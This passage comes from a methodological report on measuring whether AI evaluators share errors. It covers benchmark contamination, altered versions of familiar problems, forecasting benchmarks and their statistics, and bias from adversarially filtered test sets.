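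These comparisons need many items. The 95% confidence interval for the 30-point drop in the example runs from about 12 to 48 points. A tester needs about 680 items in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

### GSM1k

An early matched set is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wanted to know whether models had memorised GSM8K, and built the new set as follows:

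1. People wrote 2,108 school maths problems without any help from AI. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce one that took a similar number of steps.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, and a further audit left 1,375.
3. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to make the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8K. This left 1,205.

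They then checked whether the new problems matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have memorised it, did about equally well on both sets.

Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have a larger drop, as one would expect if it had been in their training data. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so even a model with a clear drop could do some arithmetic.

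The true effect of memorisation may have been somewhat larger than the measured drop in scores. GSM8K has ambiguous questions and wrong answers in its key, while the second round of solving removed many such problems from GSM1k. The cleaner items should have raised scores on GSM1k and hidden part of the effect.

GSM1k can no longer serve as a set of unseen problems. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it.

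### Refreshed tests and unpublished problems

Some testers now replace their items regularly. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run models on maths competitions soon after the problems come out, and their leaderboard marks any model released after the competition. They found that scores on AIME 2024, which had been online for some time, were often inflated by 10–20%. The best models still did very well on fresh problems, with GPT-5 averaging 91% on four competitions from 2025.

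School competitions have since become too easy for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena has retired them and now takes problems from new research papers. One of its sets has 387 problems dated December 2025 to October 2026, of which only 157 are still in active use.

Comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff is less reliable if nobody has matched the problems for difficulty. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competitions from before its cutoff. The advantage was consistent on one olympiad but mixed or reversed on others, probably because some years' problems are harder. Only 29 problems, a fifth of the set, came from after the cutoffs of all three models compared.

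*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent test of current models on unpublished material. Physicists contributed 50 calculations whose answers, as far as the researchers knew, were not public. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for each. Five AI agents tried all 50 twice, once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
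|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Recalling published answers can't explain these results, but the agents may have recalled published formulas. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, yet the five agents together solved 174 problems without web search and 177 with it. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. An agent could derive some formulas for itself, but one problem uses notation that a person could understand only by reading the background paper. Testers should therefore distinguish items that only have new answers from items whose formulas and notation are also new, because two evaluators that don't remember the answer to a new calculation may still share a formula they learned from the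 same paper.

At first, Chandra and colleagues marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the contributing experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answers agreed with the corrected versions. New items carry this risk because few people have read them, so their answer keys need review before a tester counts shared errors. The researchers also found two questions that left a convention unspecified, and accepted each choice the agents had made.

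Testers also learn little about shared errors from new items when the evaluators make hardly any errors. Without web search, Astra and Opus each missed four problems, so they could have shared at most four mistakes. To compare the best models' mistakes, a tester needs harder items, or familiar ones changed so that the memorised answer is wrong.

### How to alter a familiar item

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a losing door that the contestant didn't pick and offers a swap. Swapping wins two times out of three. If the host instead offers the swap only when the contestant has picked the car, swapping always loses, but an evaluator that repeats the famous solution will still recommend it.

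The same approach works in other fields:

- For a riddle, the tester removes the trick. A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain except that Monday is three days after Friday.
- For a medical case, the tester keeps the familiar signs but adds a fact that rules out the usual diagnosis.
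- For a maths problem, the tester changes a condition on which the known method depends. Making the towers of cubes seven high instead of eight is one such change.

An item can also be reversed. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a method in which a model hides one of the numbers in a problem, states the original answer, and asks for the hidden number. For example, the question about Marin and Nancy becomes: "They eat the same number of apples each day and 240 between them in 30 days. How many does each eat a day?" Reciting the original answer, 240, no longer helps. A second model checks that the new problem has exactly one solution and doesn't reveal it.

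The tester must also run the unaltered original. An evaluator that fails both versions may just be bad at probability, so its failure on the altered one is not evidence of memorisation. A rewording that keeps the meaning is also useful. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that an evaluator working from memory may fail a reworded problem with the same meaning, and may repeat its old answer when a small edit changes the meaning. Combining the two kinds of edit gives four versions of the problem, including the original.

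| Version | Right answer | An evaluator that solves the problem | An evaluator that recalls the famous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Monty Hall | Swap | Swap | Swap |
| Original, retold with a clerk and three envelopes | Swap | Swap | May fail |
| Host offers a swap only if the first pick was right | Stay | Stay | Swap |
| Altered rule, retold with the clerk and envelopes | Stay | Stay | Less likely to say "swap" |

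The last row tests whether "swap" comes from memory or from something else, such as a general bias towards surprising answers to puzzles. If evaluators still answer "swap" when the puzzle no longer mentions doors or a car, the famous wording is probably not the cause.

The edit should be small. Li and colleagues changed as few words as possible in their everyday scenarios and had five people judge each version. They kept a pair only if at least four people agreed on the right choice for each version. They also made control versions with an irrelevant clause. In one scenario the couch is too heavy to carry, while in its control the couch has a light grey cover. If evaluators change their answers when told about the cover, they are reacting to the extra text rather than its meaning.

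### How often models give the remembered answer

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles like the one about the cowboy and removed the trick from each. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version ten times. They were right on 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. People scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones, so the altered versions weren't harder for everyone.

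To test for memorisation directly, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model recited a riddle more accurately, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. General ability would help with both versions, so this difference is good evidence that memorisation caused some of the errors.

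In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. But a model can look for a trick without giving the old answer, and two models could invent different tricks. The question "How is this possible?" also invites a clever explanation. To count shared recall, a tester should record whether each wrong answer is the original riddle's answer.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made small edits to well-known puzzles that rendered them trivial. When two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got these wrong, they usually gave the answer to the original puzzle. All the models did better when the trivial version had a different story, which supports the explanation that they were remembering the originals. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25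 classic puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but often repeated the stock solution when it no longer applied.

Fairly recent models can still fail altered versions of the Monty Hall problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that several models recommended swapping in a version where the right answer was to stay. Models that did not reason step by step before answering, including GLM 5 and Grok 4, did worst across the paper's disguised versions of classic probability problems.

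#### Mathematics

Researchers have sometimes taken lower scores on altered maths problems as evidence of memorisation when the altered problems were harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 GSM8K questions, made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and reported that models did worse on the new versions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the original 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also had larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the significance in about half of those cases. With only 100 original questions, the lack of a significant change in the other twelve models doesn't prove that they had memorised nothing.

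*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored only 1.3 percentage points lower on 1,000 questions from the same altered set. Changing names and numbers is a weak test anyway, because a memorised method still works on the altered questions.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) pairs each of 279 hard competition problems with a simple edit, after which the usual method still works, and a hard edit, after which it fails. All the models did worse on the hard edits, and many of their mistakes came from using the old method without checking that it still worked. Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could make this worse. In *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the problems with simple edits and 84% of those with hard ones. Memorisation does not explain the whole gap, because the hard edits also require harder mathematics.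 The tester should count the wrong answers that exactly match what the old method would give.

Edits that make the text hard to read can also give misleading results. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME problems, including scrambling the text. Most leading models coped, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average. The paper attributes this to the model treating the strange text as an attack, a cause unrelated to memorisation.

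#### Medical cases

Clinical studies show why controlling for memorisation matters. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that invite a habitual response. In one, a patient is on a blood thinner, which would normally suggest a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Some others give a reading just past the usual treatment threshold, then explain why the threshold doesn't apply. About half of the 100 questions include an option to seek more information.

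Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. However, the questions have no unaltered versions for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the models' difficulty came from relying on familiar patterns. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% and consistently wrong on 40%. The researchers take this as evidence that the questions weren't faulty, because they would expect faulty questions to produce inconsistent answers. But a good evaluator would also be consistently marked wrong on a question with a wrong answer key.

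Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) produced 5,383 pairs of cases for *MedEinst*. Each pair has an original and an altered version that replaces the decisive symptoms, so that the correct diagnosis changes to a specified competing diagnosis. They counted how often a model that had diagnosed the original correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered version.

| Model | Correct on the original | Kept the old diagnosis when the case changed | Correct on both |
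|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 12.4% |

These rates seem to be strong evidence of habit, but guessing could also produce them. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the source data rated the two leading diagnoses almost equally likely. A model that chose between those two at random would be right on half the originals and would keep the old diagnosis in half of the altered versions. GPT-5's figures are close to both. The tester could distinguish habit from guessing by running each case several times, because a model that was guessing would change its diagnosis from run to run.

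Chen and colleagues report how often each model kept the old diagnosis, but not how often two models both kept it on the same case, which is what matters for a panel. If the reported rates for GPT-5 and Gemini also held on the cases they both first diagnosed correctly, both models would have kept the old diagnosis on between 13% and 52% of those cases. A tester can find the actual overlap by comparing the models' answers case by case.

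#### Do newer models still do it?

Newer models generally do better, but results from 2026 show the problem persists. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop on the altered riddles, while Claude Opus 4.6 was among those with the largest. The models answered the riddles without extended reasoning and were asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the experiment probably overstates how often they fail when they can reason at length. None of the altered-item tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the models that did best on the unpublished physics problems.

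A model may give an answer that fits the old problem without remembering that problem. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) covers puzzles in which a solver works out an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. When researchers changed the sentences, some answers contradicted the new text. The models might have remembered the published solution or assumed that the language works like widely spoken ones. Writing a similar puzzle from scratch would help separate these explanations, because models could still make that assumption but would have no published solution to remember.

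### How an item can fail to be new

Developers don't always disclose when a model's training data ends, and the data may only thinly cover the last few months before the stated date. A tester can estimate the cutoff by asking about minor events month by month and seeing where the right answers stop. Items written well after the estimated date are safer.

A developer may keep training a model after its cutoff, using newer text or material that users have sent it, including the test itself. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to commercial models to test them, so they held back some finished problems that had passed the same checks as the rest. If an updated evaluator improves from 80% to 92% on the items it has already received but stays at 80% on the reserved ones, the used items have probably leaked into its training data.

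If an evaluator can search the web, the tester should run the items with and without access and read the search logs. Even when the answer isn't online, a related paper can mislead several evaluators in the same way. One TheoPhysEval problem required agents to adapt a published calculation from five dimensions to four. With web search on, Gemini and GLM both used the five-dimensional formulas. Opus made a similar mistake on another problem, taking its starting data from a paper instead of the question.

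**A model helped to write the item.** Some of the physicists used AI while solving their problems, and Chandra and colleagues say they can't rule out that this leaked the problems. Models that write items can also introduce mistakes that other models then share. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* had leading models write medical questions for one another. They answered the questions about equally well, but some wrote more valid questions than others. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the three models that vetted the altered cases in MedEinst, and both then took the test, though physicians also checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%. A tester should ask item writers to record any AI help, and compare each evaluator's results on the items its own model family helped with to its results on the rest.

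**Newly written problems can closely resemble old ones.** Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 were already online in a similar form, although the organisers had written them for a new competition. Automatic searches often miss such cases. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 check Google results for multiple-choice questions, and it flagged 47% of TruthfulQA, a well-known test of common misconceptions, as already online. The tool's flags are correct 86% of the time, but its published scores imply that it finds only about 56% of the online items that people can find. It also looks for exact or nearly exact copies, so it would miss a reworded problem.

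The tester can instead ask an expert, or a model outside the panel, to name the known problem most similar to the new item. In the study with the altered Monty Hall problem, some of the stronger models recognised the originals behind the disguised versions without being asked. If the known problem is a close match, the tester can change the new item so that the known problem's solution fails.

PHYRD, a set of physics problems, includes this kind of change by design. *PHYRD* (2026) reports that 63 of its problems require the solver to derive a published result and 43 change the theoretical conditions, with a record of what differs from the source. It also describes plans to add dated problems from new papers.

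### Shared errors on problems nobody has seen

Evaluators that agree on a truly new item cannot be recalling its answer, but they may still be relying on a shared heuristic or false belief.

The six open-weight models that leaned towards walking to a nearby car wash also leaned towards walking when Li and colleagues asked about filling a tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across the three errands, they were right on only 9 of 108 prompts. The petrol station question had no famous answer, so a shared preference for walking short distances explains the errors better than memorisation does. Five of the six models came from the Qwen family, though, so this is only weak evidence about panels from different companies.

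Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek, models from three different companies, made the same mistake on the physics calculation that had to be adapted to four dimensions. Without web access, they all calculated lengths where the problem required areas. The answer was unpublished, so they can't have copied it. They may have learned the same association from the literature, or the problem's terse wording may have misled all three.

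Models also apply learned conventions to new items. Liu examined a chemistry question on which four models all gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. Chemists usually report such energies per mole, and models that have learned this convention will probably follow it in similar new questions. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the question specifies the unit.

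Evaluators that share a false belief can still agree on the right answer to a new problem and change it correctly when an edit reverses the answer. Suppose a country has just raised its tax-free allowance from 10,000 to 12,000, and every evaluator still believes the old figure. A tester writes a new item about someone who earns 9,000, and all the evaluators correctly say that no tax is due. The tester changes the income to 13,000, and they all correctly say that tax is due. But they would all be wrong about someone who earns 11,000. To find the error, the tester has to choose an income between the two allowances and look up the current law.

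## Using questions whose answers arrive after the evaluation

Unlike a question about current tax law, a question about the future has no settled answer to look up. An evaluator asked in December whether a central bank will cut interest rates in January can't have memorised the outcome or learned it from a faulty answer key. The bank's decision later provides the answer from outside the panel.

Evaluators may still agree because they share a heuristic, rely on the same misleading article, or copy the same betting odds.

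The questions needn't be about world affairs. A tester interested in how evaluators judge software can ask whether a proposed fix will still be in use in 90 days.

### Procedure and scoring

1. Write the resolution rule before asking anyone. It should state what counts as "yes", the deadline, which source decides, and what happens if that source publishes nothing.
2. Ask each evaluator separately for a probability. Save it with the date, the prompt, the reasoning trace and any search results, and lodge a copy with someone who can confirm later that nobody changed it.
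3. Record a reference forecast, such as a market price, at the same moment.
4. Wait until the deadline.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the forecasts apply the rule. Cancel the question if the rule turns out not to settle it.
6. Score the forecasts.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

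Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, show why counting right and wrong predictions isn't enough. In their example, an event has a 60% chance of happening, and Alice says 60% while Bob says 100%. Both predict "yes", so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

### What the live tests show

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with 500 questions per round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices. The institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

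The gap between AI models and superforecasters has closed quickly. In October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101. The median public forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

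The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, though, and the newer systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using the 2024 human forecasts as the baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

FutureEval, a tournament series on the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids the problem by giving people and AI bots the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

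| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to be significant (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena test takes its events from a prediction market and gives every model the same news and prices. On 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market price scored 0.187, a difference within the margin of error. Giving every model the same news makes the comparison fair, but it is a drawback for studying shared error, because one misleading article could mislead them all.

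FutureX asks for answers instead of probabilities, so a tester can also count matching wrong answers. Its four levels run from single-choice questions to open-ended questions about volatile quantities. They count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the overall score, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026). The questions change every week. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) found visible swings between four rounds in April and May 2026, so scores are best compared within a round.

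These rankings measure how accurate each system is, but not whether two systems make the same mistakes, which is harder to measure than it seems.

### Identical errors without a shared mistake

When two evaluators each give an event a 70% chance, both are off by 30 points if it happens and by 70 points if it doesn't. Their errors are identical either way, even if 70% was the correct probability.

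To see how much this matters, let q be the event's true probability given the information available at the time, p an evaluator's forecast, and o the outcome. The error splits into two parts:

p − o = (p − q) + (q − o)

The first part is misjudgement. The second is luck, and every evaluator that answers the question gets the same luck. If two evaluators' misjudgements are unrelated to each other and to the luck, the correlation between their errors is

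L / (L + M)

where L is the average of q(1 − q), the variance due to luck, and M is the variance of each evaluator's misjudgement. Say every event has a true chance of 20% or 80%, which makes L 0.16, and each evaluator typically misjudges by 10 points, which makes M 0.01. The correlation is 0.16/0.17, or 0.94, although the evaluators have no misjudgement in common. Better forecasters have a smaller M, so their errors correlate even more.

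One remedy is to group the forecasts and check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If both evaluators said 70% on 200 questions and 140 of the events happened, the results show no sign of a shared bias at that level. If only 120 happened, both evaluators probably overestimated the chances.

This takes a lot of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the true rate is 60% and not 70%, the tester needs

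n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 172

So the test needs about 170 independent questions with forecasts near 70%. If only a tenth of an evaluator's forecasts fall in that range, it needs about 1,700 questions in total. Detecting a gap of five points instead of ten takes roughly four times as many.

Comparing an evaluator's forecast with a reference forecast, such as a market price, removes the effect of chance in the outcome. If the evaluator's forecast is p, the market price is r and the outcome is o, the evaluator's error minus the market's error is (p − o) − (r − o) = p − r, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The tester can then check whether two evaluators depart from the market in the same direction.

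Such departures aren't necessarily mistakes, since both evaluators may have accounted for something that traders missed. Deciding that still requires the outcomes. If the market gave a 60% probability and both evaluators gave 70% on each of 200 questions, 140 of the events happening would support the evaluators, and 120 would support the market.

### Do models err in the same direction?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had already resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work as a single oracle with some noise added.

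That conclusion is too strong, because the figure includes luck. Spiro's correlations, Brier scores and average biases allow a rough correction. Together they imply that the covariance between two models' errors was about 0.125. Metaculus's human forecasters had a combined Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. That score combines luck with the crowd's misjudgement, so luck can account for at most 0.084, or about two thirds of the covariance.

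At least a third therefore seems to be misjudgement that the models share. Some of it may only be missing information, since the models saw each question's title and background, while the human forecasters could follow the news.

The average errors are clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", Claude by 7 points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. With 568 questions, the standard error from chance is at most about 1.2 points (√(0.084/568) = 0.012), so an unlucky run of "no" outcomes can't explain the result unless many of the questions depended on the same events.

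These are old models working without search, and current forecasting bots may lean differently. Their instructions may also give them a shared lean. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This should reduce overestimates of "yes", but any overcorrection would affect every bot with that prompt.

### When averaging helps

For any set of forecasts on one question, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. If two evaluators say 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The variance is 0.01, so the average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. If both had said 70%, the variance would have been zero and averaging would not have reduced the error.

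The variance among the forecasts doesn't depend on the outcome, so a tester can calculate the gain from averaging before the answer arrives. Calculating how wrong the forecasts are on average requires the answer.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried this on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. They looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question from five available models. The best combination had two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

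Grok ranked only third for accuracy on its own, yet excluding it lowered the score by about 1.7 points (on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100). Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues compared the models' forecasts rather than their errors, so luck didn't inflate the similarity. But they chose the best allocation and scored it on the same 113 questions, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated, and they gave no confidence intervals.

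Adding forecasters can also make a team's forecasts worse. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Over the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that every forecaster shares. The mean of Spiro's three models still overestimates "yes" by about 11 points. Forecasters had this problem before language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines a forecast of COVID-19 cases that combined the forecasts of many research groups. The combined forecast cut the error of a simple baseline by 34%, compared with 33% for the best single model. It would have cut the error by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated.

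Later answers allow a correction that averaging can't provide. A tester can use resolved questions to fit a curve that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies, then apply it to new forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that this improved Metaculus bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

### Past events treated as future ones

Answers can take months to arrive, so researchers often ask about past events instead and try to restrict the model to what people knew at the time. Later information leaks in anyway, and if it reaches every evaluator, they will agree and be right without having forecast anything.

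Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways that information about later events can leak into an evaluation. Date limits on web searches are unreliable because pages change without a new publication date. Even when the pages are old, the choice of which ones to return can hint at later events. A search for "Wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. GPT-4o's responses denied any knowledge of events after October 2023, but when a prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the date of a meeting held that month. The date may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible meeting.

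Telling a model to ignore what happened after a cutoff date doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge comes from after that date.

Spiro tried to remove leaked questions by dropping the 27% on which all three models were extremely confident and right. But some of those questions were probably easy rather than leaked. Dropping only correct answers also makes the models look worse on what remains, so the filtered results aren't an unbiased estimate either.

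Strict controls may make tests on past events usable. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* reports that scores on past events were consistent with scores on live ones, though the live comparison covers a single week. Live questions are safer for supporting a claim about shared error.

### Other ways to be misled

A hundred questions may all depend on one election, including who will win each state, which party will control the Senate and how markets will react. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could bet everything on one winner and have an even chance of topping the leaderboard. If the members of a panel all misjudge the election in the same way, that single error could be mistaken for a hundred separate ones.

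If 170 questions cover 17 events, with ten questions per event, and the errors within an event correlate at 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 31 independent questions (170 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The tester should spread questions over many unrelated events and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole events instead of single questions.

Questions that resolve quickly are also a biased sample. The question "Will this happen before 2036?" can resolve as "yes" next year but not as "no" until 2036. A tester who scores whatever has resolved so far will therefore collect too many "yes" outcomes, which could hide the bias that Spiro found. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way. They propose including a question only if every possible answer could be confirmed by the scoring date.

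Questions that resolve quickly are also concentrated in certain subjects. Sport makes up 76% of the events in Yang and colleagues' results. A panel that shares no errors about basketball may still share some about economic policy.

Vague rules for settling a question can produce the same problem as a wrong answer key. Suppose the question is whether a company will "release" a product by June, and the company announces it in May but ships it in July. Evaluators that all said 90% may have taken "release" to mean "announce" and been right on that reading. The tester should cancel such a question rather than count it as a shared error.

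Finally, evaluators may copy a market price. ForecastBench includes the price in the prompt for its market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price, and found that 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better. On this scale, where higher is better, ForecastBench's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price would have scored 70.9.

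If five evaluators all answer 36% because that is the market price, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the price itself. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster may reach the same number independently. The tester can run each evaluator with and without the price and see how much of the agreement remains when the price is withheld. Evaluators with web access may find the price themselves, so including questions that no market covers also helps.

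### Judgements that no event will settle

No future event will settle many of the judgments evaluators make, such as whether an essay deserved a 7, whether a summary was fair, or whether a chatbot should have refused a request.

Some questions that sound like forecasts have the same problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, names conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash, as a remaining challenge for AI forecasters. The forecast for a Democratic win can't be checked if the Democrats lose, and if they win, nobody observes what the market would have done had they lost.

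Consistency checks can expose some errors without an answer key, as can the contradictions that Gorbett and colleagues counted. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that gives each main party a 60% chance of winning the same election, which must be wrong whoever wins. However, even a perfectly consistent panel can be wrong, and Yang and colleagues found that most models already handle this kind of logic well.

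The tester can also ask evaluators to predict a later event that bears on their judgement. Evaluators that rate a study's methods can predict whether another laboratory will replicate its result, and those that review a legal argument can predict whether the appeal will succeed. These outcomes are only proxies for quality, since sound studies sometimes fail to replicate and good arguments sometimes lose.

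The evaluators can also predict the verdict of an expert panel that hasn't met yet. This prevents memorisation and gives a definite answer, but evaluators who share a bias with the experts will still agree with them.

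## Avoiding bias when items are selected against the models being compared

A good evaluator may get 97% of ordinary items right, so a test of 1,000 items would yield only 30 mistakes to study. Test makers therefore often write a large pool of items, run a few models on them, and keep only the items those models get wrong. Researchers call this adversarial filtering. It lets experts spend their time on questions that can expose mistakes, and it leaves future models room to improve.

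The trouble comes when a tester uses the surviving items to compare the same models, or models related to them.

### How a filter changes error rates, correlations and answer keys

Suppose evaluators A, B and C each err on 30% of items, and A's errors correlate with B's at 0.4 and not at all with C's. If the tester keeps only the items that A gets wrong, A's error rate becomes 100%. By the formula for false agreement, A and B both err on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 17.4% of the original items, so B errs on 0.174/0.3 = 58% of those that remain. C still errs on 0.09/0.3 = 30% of them, so the three error rates now differ even though the evaluators were equally accurate on the original items.

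More generally, if the filter model and another evaluator both have error rate p, the other evaluator errs on a fraction p + ρ(1 − p) of the surviving items, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.2 would err on 44% of the items and look much better than B, although it is no more accurate.

Keeping only the items that at least one member of the panel gets wrong can make independent errors look negatively correlated. Suppose A and C make independent errors on 100 items. Both err on 9, A alone errs on 21, C alone errs on 21, and neither errs on 49, which the tester discards. Each evaluator now errs on 30 of the remaining 51 items (58.8%), and both err on 9 of them (17.6%), about half the 34.6% expected from independent errors. The correlation is (0.176 − 0.346)/(0.588 × 0.412) = −0.70. A developer who saw this figure would wrongly conclude that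 A and C are unusually good at catching each other's mistakes.

This is a case of collider bias. As *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) explains, selecting cases by a shared effect of two causes typically produces a correlation between the causes, even if they are independent. Here a mistake by either evaluator is enough to keep an item, so if A got a surviving item right, C must have got it wrong. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes the medical version, Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients because either one can put a person in hospital.

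With a panel of two, this rule can never produce a positive correlation, so it is a very poor filter for studying shared error. Even A and B, which do share errors, would show a correlation of −0.42.

Filtering also raises the share of items with a wrong answer key. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidates have a wrong key, and the filter model solves 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound items and all 50 items with a wrong key, assuming the model never happens to match a wrong key. Wrong keys then make up 50/240 of the set, or about 21%. If the model solved 95% of the sound items, they would make up just over half, so the problem gets worse as models improve.

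### Tests built against older language models

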